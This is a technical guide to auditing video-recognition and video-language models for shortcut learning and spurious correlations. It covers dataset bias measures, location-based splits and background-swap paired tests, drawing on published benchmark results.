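# Auditing AI systems that take video input for shortcut learning and spurious correlations

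## What a shortcut is and what an audit has to show

An action-recognition model identifies what a person in a short video is doing. Given a clip of someone playing the violin on a baseball field, it may answer "playing baseball". *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) uses this example to illustrate a failure, which it then measures on videos that place a person performing one action against the background of another. Slow-Only, a standard model, named the background's action in 26.24% of these clips and the person's action in 11.71%. In ordinary footage, baseball is usually played on a baseball field, so a model that relies on the field is usually right but can fail when someone does something else there.

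A decision rule of this kind is called a shortcut. It works on data like the training data but relies on a cue that does not determine the right answer. The statistical link behind it is a spurious correlation, here between the field and the label "playing baseball", which holds in the collected videos but may not hold elsewhere. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) notes that researchers often treat the two terms as synonyms. An auditor needs both terms to distinguish a pattern in the data from the model's reliance on it.

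In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner's posture. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped cases like this with various machine-learning failures under the name "shortcut learning".

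### The formal definition

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, wrote their definition for robots, but it fits any system that takes video. Let x be the video and y the right answer. A set of relevant factors u (the movement of the arm, the bow on the strings) and a set of irrelevant factors v (the field, the light, the camera angle) together generate the video, so x = g(u, v). The right answer depends on u alone:

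p(y | x) = p(y | u)

A shortcut becomes available when u and v are dependent in the training data:

p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) · p_train(v)

Since u determines y, whatever travels with u also predicts y. A model π has taken the shortcut when its answer depends on v as well as on u:

π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u)

*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) lists the method, place and period of data collection among the sources of dependence between u and v. Objects that people wear or hold can serve as v, as can the background. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, point out that a swimsuit can indicate "swimming" and a guitar "guitar playing", although people swim without swimsuits and hold guitars without playing them. Swimsuits, guitars and baseball fields are static cues, meaning that they are visible in a single frame, unlike motion.

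### Why a test set from the same source cannot reveal it

Developers usually split one collection of videos at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then have the same dependence between u and v, so the shortcut improves accuracy on the test set as much as on the training set.

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 violin clips and 1,000 baseball clips. Of the violin clips, 950 are set in a room and 50 on a field, and the baseball clips have the opposite split. A rule that classifies clips by setting alone scores about 95% on held-out clips from this collection. So does a rule based only on movement that gets one clip in twenty wrong. On new clips where each action takes place equally often in both settings, the setting rule drops to 50% while the movement rule stays at 95%.

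The ordinary test set does contain some evidence of the shortcut. The setting rule gets every odd clip wrong, so an auditor who had labelled the settings could examine those clips separately. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, represents a spurious correlation as a pair of one answer and one attribute, and the obvious way to separate the odd clips is to group the test set by such pairs. But somebody has to suspect the setting first, and when the correlation is perfect there are no odd clips to examine.

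Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would each have worked as a rule on the training pictures, so tests on similar pictures could not show which rule the network had learned.

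*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that training the same model design on the same data can produce many different models that score equally on held-out data but behave differently in deployment. The training procedure picks among them arbitrarily. An audit result therefore applies only to the trained weights tested, and a retrained model needs a new audit even if it gets the same score.

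Video datasets are especially prone to shortcuts because the same places recur in them. EPIC-Kitchens, a dataset of first-person kitchen videos, lets researchers compare a model's accuracy in kitchens from its training data with its accuracy in new ones. In *Bridging Modalities and Transferring Knowledge* (2025), the baseline model named the action correctly in 39.9% of clips from familiar kitchens and 25.4% from new ones. The dataset's original paper, *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), had reported 20.5% and 10.9% respectively. These gaps mean that a score from familiar kitchens overstates how well the model will do in new ones. They do not prove a shortcut, because new kitchens also contain new objects, and *An Evaluation of Action Recognition Models on EPIC-Kitchens* (2019) found that models generalised less well to those.

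### When context is evidence

The formulas leave one decision to people, namely which factors belong in u. That depends on the job.

A snowy slope is good evidence of skiing, so a broadcaster sorting its archive by sport loses very little if the model relies on the slope. Removing the background can even reduce accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues cut it out and gave the Slow-Only model just the person, accuracy on ordinary clips of 50 actions fell from 49.93% to 23.46%. *Mimetics* (2019), which collects mimed actions, gives parasailing and driving a tractor as actions that can be identified from the surroundings alone. It also includes footballers miming bowling on a football pitch, where the surroundings suggest the wrong action.

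Now a ski patrol wants the same model to detect when someone has fallen. Snow is as strongly correlated with skiing as before, but it doesn't show whether the person is upright or lying still, so a model that answers "skiing" because of the snow will give the same answer for an injured person. Training data for fall detection can also introduce shortcuts. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually train fall detectors on small, staged datasets that lack diversity, and that it remains unclear how useful these detectors are outside those datasets. If the staged falls were all filmed in the same room, a model can learn to use the room as a cue for falling.

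The statistical definition of a spurious correlation, as one that is not causal, is too strict because a cue can be useful without causing the answer. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the brightness of the night, which a forecaster could use successfully to predict the tide because the moon governs both. Its review of 287 machine-learning papers found that only 4% relied on a causal definition. The reasons papers gave for objecting to a correlation were that it would not generalise (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or would not be used by a human (18%), and some papers gave several of these reasons. Those that cited generalisation rarely specified the new conditions in which the correlation should hold.

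*Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, offers the more practical criterion that a cue becomes harmful when it alone triggers a label, even though the labelled object is absent. For the patrol, testing this would mean showing the model an empty slope. The criterion needs care when the model must pick a label from a list, since "skiing" may be the least bad choice for an empty slope.

The intended use must therefore be written down before testing starts. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as judging evidence against a specified claim, a scope and a set of criteria. "The model recognises skiing" is too loose to audit. "The system flags a person lying on an open slope, in daylight, from the resort's fixed cameras, in at least 95% of cases" would be specific enough, and it puts the snow in v.

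### Three kinds of system

A recognition model takes a sample of frames from a video and returns one label from a fixed list. The baseline in *Scaling Egocentric Vision* averaged its predictions over 25 samples from each action segment, and the 2019 EPIC-Kitchens evaluation compared models on 8 segments per clip. CLIP and SigLIP2, which match an image against written labels, can do the same task with one frame, and Zhou and colleagues gave them the middle frame of each video. A model that receives one frame can use only static cues, even if the benchmark is named for actions.

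A video-language model receives a video and text, usually a question, and answers in text. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns sampled frames into numerical features, a connector converts the features into a form the language model can take in alongside words, and the language model writes the answer. The model can take in only a limited amount of input, so a long video requires a choice between more frames and more detail per frame, and heavy compression can lose brief events and small objects. When Zhou and colleagues sampled frames evenly through each video, using more frames led to more correct answers and fewer errors towards the background. An auditor should find out the sampling rate early. If ten frames are spread over a ten-minute recording, they are about a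 minute apart, and the model receives no frame of a fall that happens between two of them. The text is also an input, so the wording of the question can serve as a shortcut too.

A vision-language agent uses a vision-language model to pursue a goal over several steps. At each step it chooses where to look or what to do, and it may give a final answer at the end. Wu and colleagues describe systems in which the language model acts as a controller that breaks up the task and selects tools, and settings where actions change what the camera shows next. A vision-language-action model is the robotic version, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Xing and colleagues found such models associating a camera angle with a task and ignoring the instruction. The frames an agent sees depend on its earlier choices, so two runs on the same item may not contain the same evidence.

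### Three claims that need separate evidence

An audit report can make three different claims about a shortcut:

1. The data contain it: u and v are dependent in the training set.
2. The test permits it: a rule based on v would score well on the test.
3. The model uses it: changing v while u stays the same changes the answer.

Finding a shortcut in the data does not show that the model uses it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a model can extract it (its availability), and both affect whether the model relies on the feature. A model may also have learned a shortcut in earlier training on data the auditor never saw, so finding no shortcut in the latest dataset is weak evidence that the model uses none.

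An auditor can show that a test permits a shortcut by finding a way to pass it without the intended evidence. Wu and colleagues note that many video questions can be answered from the text alone, a single frame or static appearance. A blind baseline, the score a model reaches without the video, shows whether text alone is enough. If the blind baseline is high, passing the test is not good evidence that a model used the video, though it may have done so. A dataset that makes a good test can also make poor training material. In text question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that TriviaQA was the best of its datasets at exposing reliance on shortcuts, but training on it made a model almost five times more reliant on them than training on two datasets that were worse at exposing that reliance.

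Showing that the model uses the shortcut requires an intervention. The auditor changes one cue in a video, keeps the rest the same, and runs a paired test that compares the same model's answers on the original and altered versions. Background-swap tests work this way. It also matters which wrong answer the model gives. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Slow-Only named neither the person's action nor the background's in about 62% of clips, but those errors might come from general fragility, such as trouble with edited footage. The 26.24% of clips that it labeled with the background's action are the evidence for background bias, the tendency to predict the action that usually goes with a background instead of the one performed.

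Geirhos and colleagues propose a rule from animal psychology for results that fit either reading: a model should not get credit for a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain what it did. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, which seems right for an audit.

### What access the auditor has

The access a developer gives an auditor determines which of these claims the auditor can test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and studies the answers, from white-box access to the weights and internal activations, with a gray-box level in between. Separately, "outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code, documentation and logs. In practice, outside auditors of the most advanced systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

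An auditor who can see only the system's answers can run a paired test, provided they can name the cue and alter it. Answers alone are a poor basis for claims about the training data, and an auditor making such claims needs the data. Access to the weights helps most when nobody knows which cue to suspect and the auditor has to search inside the model. To check whether a test permits a shortcut, the auditor needs the test items and any capable model to try them on, but no access to the audited system.

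Auditors sometimes gain more from extra queries and computing capacity than from deeper access to a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied all three together on three tasks. For estimating a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the model's internals. For detecting whether a developer had substituted false responses, access was decisive. For detecting lies by language models, only the first layer of internal access was crucial, and further access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. They did not test video models, but a paired test on a known cue resembles the fairness audit because it also uses the model's answers to estimate an average difference between two conditions. An auditor who suspects a specific cue would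 therefore probably do better to ask for more test clips than for the model's weights.

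## Checking the training data for scenes and objects that predict the answer

An audit starts with the training data, if the auditor can get them, because looking for a shortcut there takes the least effort. The auditor checks how often someone could name the right answer from the room or the objects alone, without seeing what anyone does. If the figure is high, the data contain a shortcut, but the model may not use it.

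The check has four steps:

1. List the cues that should not decide the answer. These follow from the written statement of intended use. For a fall detector they might be the room, the camera position, the furniture and the clothing.
2. Label every clip for each cue. File records often give the camera, site and date, and a pretrained network can supply much of the rest. Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, ran a scene-recognition network over Kinetics, a large collection of YouTube action clips that has no scene labels, and used its output as the labels.
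3. Train a simple classifier to predict the answer from the cue labels and nothing else, then score it on clips held back from its training.
4. Compare that score with guessing.

For a single cue such as the room, an auditor can replace the classifier with a table of counts and predict each room's most common answer for every clip filmed there. The comparison in step 4 can mislead when some answers are much more common than others. If 90% of clips show no fall, always answering "no fall" is right 90% of the time, so a room-only score of 91% is little evidence that the room predicts the answer.

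### RESOUND and the first measurements

Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, turned the comparison with guessing into one number for a whole dataset, which they called representation bias:

B(D, φ) = log [ M(D, φ) / M_rnd ]

D is the dataset and φ is a representation that keeps only part of the video, such as its objects. M(D, φ) is the best accuracy any classifier can reach from φ, and M_rnd is the accuracy of random guessing. A bias of 0 means that classifiers using only φ can do no better than random guessing.

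Choi and colleagues calculated the figure for UCF101, a set of 13,320 clips in 101 action classes. They took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, kept its weights fixed, and trained a linear classifier to predict the action from the network's 2,048 output features. The classifier got 59.7% right, against 1.0% for guessing. The ratio of the two is 59.7, and its natural logarithm is 4.09.

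RESOUND applied three such networks, trained on objects, places and attributes of people, to eight datasets. Kinetics was the largest, with 429,256 clips, and had the highest object bias. Collecting more clips in the same way doesn't reduce this bias, because the new clips are biased in the same way.

The logarithm makes datasets hard to compare, though. A cue that gives every answer away scores the logarithm of the number of classes, so a dataset with more classes has a higher ceiling. Converting the published scores back into approximate accuracies changes the picture:

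| Dataset | Classes | Guessing | Object bias | Accuracy from object features | Scene bias | Accuracy from scene features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 17% | 1.47 | 74% | 1.39 | 68% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 1.0% | 4.33 | 76% | 4.09 | 60% |
| Kinetics | 400 | 0.25% | 4.51 | 23% | 3.96 | 13% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 2.1% | 1.48 | 9% | 1.26 | 7% |

Li and colleagues built Diving48 to make static cues nearly useless. Its 18,404 clips all show a diver, a board and a pool, and the classes differ in the take-off, somersaults, twists and body position. A classifier that uses only object features labels less than a tenth of Diving48 clips correctly, compared with about three quarters of KTH clips. Yet the two datasets have almost the same object bias, which is the logarithm of that accuracy divided by the guessing rate. An auditor should therefore report the cue-only accuracy next to the guessing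 rate and leave out the logarithm.

The three networks also took whole frames as input, so the "scene" features include information about the person and the props. Within each dataset, the object, scene and people scores were similar, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the biases depend on one another.

An average over the whole dataset can hide one badly affected label, so RESOUND also computes the bias for each label. Something-Something v2, in which crowd workers film themselves handling objects, shows why this matters. Its plain backgrounds reveal little about the action, but Fukuzawa, Hara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* that paper rarely appears except under "Tearing [something] into two pieces", so a model can predict tearing from the paper alone.

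*REPAIR* (2019) resampled action datasets to raise or lower their static bias, then measured how steeply each model's accuracy changed with that bias. A slope of zero would mean that static bias did not affect the model's accuracy.

### What a list of objects gives away

*Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) represents video clips in words, which anyone can read, because it is hard to know what a network's features contain. A vision-language model describes each of eight evenly spaced frames from a clip, and a language model reduces the descriptions to lists of visible objects. A text-embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar meanings end up close together, then compares the lists with the names of the actions to classify the clip. The activity is easy to guess from "person, makeup brush, makeup sponge, makeup palette", even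 though the classifier never receives the video.

This test has two versions. The untrained version picks the action whose name is closest in meaning to the object lists, so it measures how well common-sense associations predict the action, such as a piano suggesting "playing piano". The trained version fits a linear classifier to the dataset's own training clips, so it can also learn patterns specific to that dataset, such as flower bouquets appearing in the background of "apply makeup" clips.

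| Dataset | Objects only, untrained | Objects only, trained | Test clips that objects give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 63.3% | 80.3% | 73% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9% | 60.7% | 55% |
| Something-Something v2 | 5.3% | 13.6% | 7% |

The difference between the first two columns is the most useful to an auditor, because spurious correlations in the collection would show up there. On UCF101 it is 17 points, though some of that probably has another cause, since a trained classifier also learns how the annotators used their labels. The 13.6% on Something-Something v2 is well above chance, because a random guess among 174 classes would be right about 0.6% of the time.

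RESOUND's object features scored only about 23% on Kinetics, while the object lists scored 60.7%. The formula is defined for the best possible classifier, but an auditor trains only a few, so a cue-only score is a lower bound on how well the cue can predict the answer, and a low score doesn't show that the dataset is free of the shortcut.

Automatic labels need to be checked by hand. Shvetsova and colleagues had seven people check 761 objects that a model had listed for 100 UCF101 frames. The reviewers confirmed that 87.6% were visible. Of the other 94, 45 were hallucinations, about 6% of all listed objects. Random mistakes should mostly lower the score. It would be worse if the model listed a racket because someone was swinging an arm, since information about the action would then leak into the object list and inflate the score.

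The last column of the table counts the test clips that all nine of their classifiers got right from objects alone. Without those clips, one video model's accuracy on Kinetics-400 dropped from 85.0% to 71.9%, and another's from 61.4% to 36.9%. These drops suggest that the models relied on objects, but don't prove it, because a clip that is easy to classify from its objects may be easy in other ways too.

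### Why recurring scenes are the hard case

If most of the "peeling" clips came from one household, that household's kitchen predicts peeling, and a video model can recognize the kitchen by its tiles. Neither of the checks above is likely to find this, because a scene-recognition network labels every kitchen "kitchen" and the object lists for two kitchens are much the same. An auditor has to label the specific place where each clip was filmed, using camera numbers, site names and dates or, if those are missing, by grouping frames that look nearly alike.

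Recurring scenes often enter a dataset when someone merges smaller collections, each filmed at its own site for its own purpose. Xing and colleagues worked out how strong the resulting link between scene and action is. As before, u stands for the factors that determine the answer (here, the action) and v for the irrelevant ones (here, the scene).

Suppose two sub-datasets of equal size have no actions or scenes in common. Within each one, scenes and actions are statistically independent, so the scene carries no information about the action. Entropy, written H, is the average number of bits needed to specify a variable's value. Mutual information, I(u, v), is the number of bits that knowing the scene saves when specifying the action.

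Specifying an action takes one bit to say which sub-dataset it came from, plus the bits needed within that sub-dataset. The same goes for scenes:

H(u) = 1 + ½[H(u₁) + H(u₂)]

H(v) = 1 + ½[H(v₁) + H(v₂)]

No scene occurs in both sub-datasets, so the scene reveals which one a clip came from. That saves one bit. It saves nothing further, because scene and action are independent within each sub-dataset. Hence

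I(u, v) = 1

To put this on a scale from 0 to 1, Xing and colleagues divide it by the average of the two entropies. Let C be the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). Then

2I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)] = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If all the actions and scenes are equally common, three values of C work out as follows:

| C (bits) | Each sub-dataset contains | Normalised information | Unnormalised information | Accuracy from the scene alone | Guessing |
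|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 action, 1 scene | 1 | 1 bit | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 actions, 2 scenes | 0.5 | 1 bit | 50% | 25% |
| 16 | 16 actions, 16 scenes | 0.2 | 1 bit | 6.25% | 3.1% |

In all three rows, the scene rules out half the possible actions and so doubles the accuracy of a guess. The unnormalised figure therefore stays at 1 bit, while the normalised figure falls from 1 to 0.2, which makes it look as though diversity is fixing the problem. More variety within each sub-dataset weakens the shortcut, since ruling out half of 32 actions still leaves 16 to choose from, but it cannot remove it.

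Overlap between the sub-datasets can. Xing and colleagues add up, for actions and for scenes, the share of each sub-dataset that falls on values found in both. Call the total K. It runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 4 (everything shared), and they give an upper limit on the normalised information:

(4 − K) / (C + 4 − K)

At K = 4 the limit is zero. This is too generous, because the proof can fail when the shared values aren't equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose two laboratories each film two actions from two camera positions. The first films action A in 90% of its clips and, independently, uses the left camera in 90%. The second favours action B and the right camera to the same degree. The two sub-datasets overlap completely, yet the camera position alone predicts the action 82% of the time.

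An auditor should count how often each scene occurs in each sub-dataset, not just check whether it occurs. Anyone planning a collection can remove the link by having both laboratories use the two cameras in the same proportions. This works even if the laboratories film entirely different actions, because the camera no longer indicates the laboratory.

### How separate real robot data are

Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million robot demonstrations from many separately collected sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of these to see how close they come to the case with no overlap. They converted the first camera image of each demonstration into numerical features and measured diversity within a sub-dataset as

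1 / E[exp(−t‖a − b‖²)]

where a and b are the features of two randomly chosen images, E is the average over such pairs, and t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. A sub-dataset of identical images scores 1, and the score rises as the images spread out. For separation they used the same formula with a and b drawn from different sub-datasets.

All the robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than the image and image-text datasets used for comparison, such as ImageNet and COCO. Even DROID, a recent sub-dataset whose collectors aimed for diversity, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The sub-datasets also formed separate clusters. Images from different sub-datasets were never very far apart, since most show an indoor tabletop, but they were rarely close.

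Only 165 of the 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one of the 27 sub-datasets, and only 13 of the 351 pairs of sub-datasets (3.7%) shared any task.

Some sub-datasets were also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, the background changed over time as people moved around, and the tasks changed too, so background and task became unintentionally linked. In Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so it created no shortcut. An auditor who finds clusters therefore still has to check whether the answers differ between them.

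These measurements describe the conditions under which a model can learn a shortcut. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify which correlations the large robot models exploit, but in their smaller robot experiments, models did learn shortcuts when the training data was built to meet these conditions.

### Splitting by location

A random split puts recurring scenes in both the training set and the test set. Splitting by location puts all the videos from a place in one set or the other, so no test scene appears in training. A second test set, made of other videos from the training locations, lets auditors compare performance in familiar and new places, as EPIC-Kitchens does with kitchens.

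Wildlife cameras are the classic example of scenes that can predict the answer, because each camera is fixed in one spot and photographs passing animals against the same background for months. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from 20 camera locations, reserving nine for testing and one for validation. They trained on images taken at the other ten on even days and tested on images taken there on odd days. This gave them 15,827 test images from familiar locations and 23,275 from new ones.

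Using different days for training and test footage stops a model from scoring well on near-copies taken minutes apart, but the two sets still share backgrounds. As *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) summarises the result, testing at familiar cameras substantially overstated accuracy at new ones, largely because the models learned to use the repeated background. *SatoyamaCT* (2026) still describes the drop at unseen locations as a central challenge, and *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) calls for testing at unseen sites before operational use.

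Those studies mostly concern still images and species. *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues, 2025) covers video and behaviour. The researchers collected 5,070 fifteen-second clips of wild chimpanzees from 389 camera locations and paired each with a clip from the same camera, taken close in time, that contains no chimpanzee. By giving each empty clip the behaviour label of its partner, they could train a model on the background alone without cutting anything out of the picture. They then tested every model on clips with chimpanzees.

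The scores below are mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks clips that show each behaviour above clips that don't. A perfect score is 100. The 2D network processes frames separately, while the 3D network also combines information across time.

| Model and training clips | Test at familiar locations | Test at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| No video, label frequencies only | 14.73 | 14.87 |
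| 2D network, chimpanzee clips | 41.28 | 18.08 |
| 2D network, empty clips | 30.03 | 18.27 |
| 3D network, chimpanzee clips | 49.32 | 30.89 |
| 3D network, empty clips | 31.72 | 21.38 |

At new locations, the 2D network does no better than the same network trained on footage of empty forest, although at familiar locations it appears to have learned a good deal about chimpanzees. The 3D network still clearly outperforms its background-only version at new locations, so it must be using some information from the animals.

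Brookes and colleagues report that background-only models reach roughly 65% or more of the full model's score. This comparison overstates the background's contribution, because a model with no video would reach 30% of the full model's score. At familiar locations, the background accounts for about half of the 3D network's improvement over the no-video score.

The background-only rows also show that a location split does not remove every background cue. The 3D network trained on empty clips beats the no-video score by 17 points at familiar locations and by 6.5 at new ones, so most of its advantage was apparently tied to particular places. The remainder comes from features that recur in any forest, such as the trees chimpanzees climb and the termite mounds where they feed. The scene and object checks are therefore still necessary after the data have been split by location.

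Some background details are legitimate evidence rather than shortcuts. *The PanAf-SBR Dataset* (2026), on the social behaviour of wild great apes, blacked out everything except the animals, then retrained and retested a model. Its mean average precision dropped from 49.72 to 28.11. The drop shows how much the background contributes, but some of that contribution may be legitimate, such as a tree that is evidence of climbing.

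Some ecologists don't need a model that works at new locations. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) argues that the field's focus on generalising across locations doesn't match what users of these systems need in practice. This objection is fair when the cameras stay in place. If a ski resort will only ever use its own fixed cameras, later footage from those cameras is a better test of whether the model will work for the resort than footage from another resort. But a good score on that later footage won't show whether the model relies on the familiar slope.

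An auditor who receives a finished model cannot redo the split. The only way to get an equivalent test is to collect footage from many places that the developer never used, because even a thousand clips from two new rooms test the model in only two rooms.

### When the training data are closed

The developers of most commercial models don't release their training data, which rules out both the count table and the trained classifier. The untrained version of the object test still works, because it needs only the test clips and the names of the answers. If object lists alone solve 63.3% of UCF101 with no training on it, a closed model could score at least that high from general knowledge, so a score of 60% would not be evidence that it recognises actions. This version can't find links that exist only in the developer's own data, such as one between falls and the laboratory where they were all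 staged.

An auditor who can't see the training data can still create a location split by filming in private places after the model's training has ended. This guarantees that the exact scenes are new, but similar-looking scenes may still have been in the training set.

A developer that won't share its training videos may still be willing to share a table, with no footage, that counts how often each answer occurs for each site and camera. The developer could produce the table by running the auditor's script, but the auditor would have to trust that it covers all the training data. Companies that train a commercial model further on their own videos can check those videos, but this covers only the last stage of training.

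An auditor without access to the training data has to test the model directly. Fukuzawa and colleagues scored models twice on the same clips, once with the people masked out and once with the background masked out. The models were built on CLIP and trained on ordinary Kinetics-400 clips, and the test clips showed actions absent from that training. The models did considerably better with only the background than with only the person. This test needs only black-box access, but the masking itself may cause some of the errors, because a blank rectangle in place of a person is an unusual input.

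## Testing a recognition model on altered backgrounds and objects

A paired test of a recognition model usually involves cutting a person out of a clip, placing them in front of another background and running the model on both versions. The main published results date from 2019 to 2023, so they are better evidence of how these tests work than of how current models perform on them.

### Making an altered clip

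Chung, Wu and Russakovsky (2022), in *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation*, introduced HAT, a toolkit that produces altered clips without manual labelling. The procedure has four steps:

1. A segmentation network marks the pixels in each frame that belong to a person. These markings are the mask.
2. An inpainting network removes the person from a second clip and fills the gap with plausible scenery.
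3. The toolkit pastes the person from the first clip onto the empty background of the second.
4. The auditor runs the model on the original and the altered clip and compares the answers.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations in the Background and the Foreground*, give a formula for the pasting. In slightly more general notation, frame t of the altered clip is

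x̂ₜ = mₜ ⊙ xₜ + (1 − mₜ) ⊙ bₜ

Here xₜ is the original frame, bₜ is the new background, mₜ is the mask, which equals 1 on the person and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. At each pixel, one of the two terms is zero, so the pixel comes either from the person or from the new background. In HAT the background is a video, so bₜ changes over time, while Li and colleagues use a single still picture for the whole clip.

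A mask that misses part of the person can spoil the test, and Chung and colleagues found that older segmentation networks did this in some frames. They also needed clips with enough of both person and background, so they kept only those in which people filled 5% to 50% of every frame. That left 5,631 of the 19,877 validation clips in Kinetics-400.

When a person is removed from a video, a flat grey patch in their shape still shows how they moved, which is a good reason to inpaint the gap instead. Chung and colleagues kept only the person and filled the rest of the frame with the average colour of the whole dataset, because the average colour of a single frame can reveal a green pitch or a blue pool.

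An auditor can check whether the edit removed the cue. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on only the scene features of ordinary clips, then ran it on their altered clips. Its accuracy fell by a factor of about 6 to 52. Some background can still remain. Their masks for UCF101 came from boxes drawn around people, so a strip of the original scene was left in the clips.

The auditor must also decide whether objects belong with the person or with the background. HAT treats them as part of the background, so someone drinking coffee loses the mug when moved to a new background. If that background comes from a clip of someone cutting a pineapple, the pineapple remains. HAT's measure of background bias therefore includes reliance on objects.

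The auditor should record which networks were used to edit the clips. The toolkit that Chung and colleagues released uses a different inpainting network from the one in their paper, so scores on newly made clips may not exactly match the published ones.

The main test sets keep and remove different things:

| Test | Size | What remains | Sign of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person removed (HAT) | 19,877 clips | Background and objects | High accuracy |
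| Background of another action (HAT) | 5,631 clips, three new backgrounds each | The person, plus misleading scenery | The model names the background's action |
| Unrelated background (SCUBA) | 30,570 clips from Kinetics-400 | The person | Accuracy far below that on ordinary clips |
| Unrelated background, one frame frozen (SCUFO) | 30,570 clips from Kinetics-400 | The person's appearance, without movement | High accuracy |
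| Mimed actions (*Mimetics*) | 713 clips | Movement, mostly without the usual object or place | Low accuracy |

### Taking the person out

Chung and colleagues ran 74 trained models on the clips with nobody in them. The models kept about 70% of their original accuracy. The accuracy of one version of SlowFast, a network that processes video at two frame rates, fell from 78.1% to 56.1%. So these models can often name the action from the background alone. The test can't show how much a model relies on the background when a person is also visible.

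The result also depends on how the auditor removes the person. *Mimetics* describes a similar test in which grey boxes covered the people, and a network's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 38.7%. The models in HAT with about the same original accuracy still scored more than 50% with people removed. The grey boxes also hid nearby objects, which may explain part of the difference. They were unfamiliar to the network too. After retraining on clips with grey boxes, it classified 63.9% of such clips correctly, so the clips contained much more information than the first score suggested.

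Results from keeping only the person are even harder to compare. HAT cuts tightly around the body, and its models scored around 20% on these cutouts, far below their scores on the background alone. The *Mimetics* network scored 45.7% when everything outside the boxes around people was grey, which is higher than its score on the background alone, but a box around a skier also contains snow and skis. An auditor who claims that a model relies more on the background than on the person should therefore state how the edit separated the two.

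Fukuzawa and colleagues provide further evidence that unfamiliar edits lower scores. One of their CLIP-based models classified 74.4% of ordinary clips correctly, 61.6% with people masked and 19.3% with the background masked. When they blanked the background in half of the training clips, accuracy with the background masked rose to 38.0%, while accuracy with people masked hardly changed. This training may have taught the model more about people, but it probably also reduced the errors caused by unfamiliar blank backgrounds.

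Despite these problems, the test can reveal differences between models that ordinary accuracy misses. Chung and colleagues found that two network designs, TSN and TSM, were about equally accurate on ordinary clips. TSM, which does more to combine information across frames, did much better when only the person remained.

### Putting the person in the wrong scene

An auditor can use clips that combine one action with the background of another to measure how often a model predicts the person's action and how often it predicts the action associated with the background. Across the 74 models, these rates averaged 16.8% and 29.5%. Random guessing among 400 labels would produce each answer about 0.25% of the time, so the models' errors are clearly biased towards the background action.

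Chung and colleagues also varied how different the new background was. For each action, they used a scene-recognition network to find the five other actions with the most similar settings and the 200 with the least similar. SlowFast predicted the person's action in 29.2% of clips with a similar setting, 18.2% with a random one and 15.4% with a very different one. It predicted the action associated with the background in 29.4%, 33.6% and 40.0% respectively.

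Pasted clips look unnatural, though. The light on the person may not match the scene, the edges may shimmer, and the feet may float above the ground. A model might fail because of these faults rather than the new scenery.

HAT controls for editing faults by pasting the person onto the background of a different clip of the same action, such as a skier onto another ski slope. The edited clip still has those faults, but its background matches the action.

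| Model | Ordinary clips | Background of the same action | Random background: person's action | Random background: background's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | 71.8% | 60.2% | 13.3% | 28.1% |
| SlowOnly | 75.4% | 68.2% | 17.5% | 32.8% |
| SlowFast | 78.1% | 69.6% | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| TimeSformer | 78.0% | 65.3% | 15.6% | 28.8% |
| CSN, with extra training data | 82.4% | 72.9% | 25.2% | 32.2% |

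Accuracy is 7 to 13 points lower when the foreground is pasted onto a background from the same action, and another 47 to 51 points lower when the background is random. Editing faults alone therefore can't explain most of the errors.

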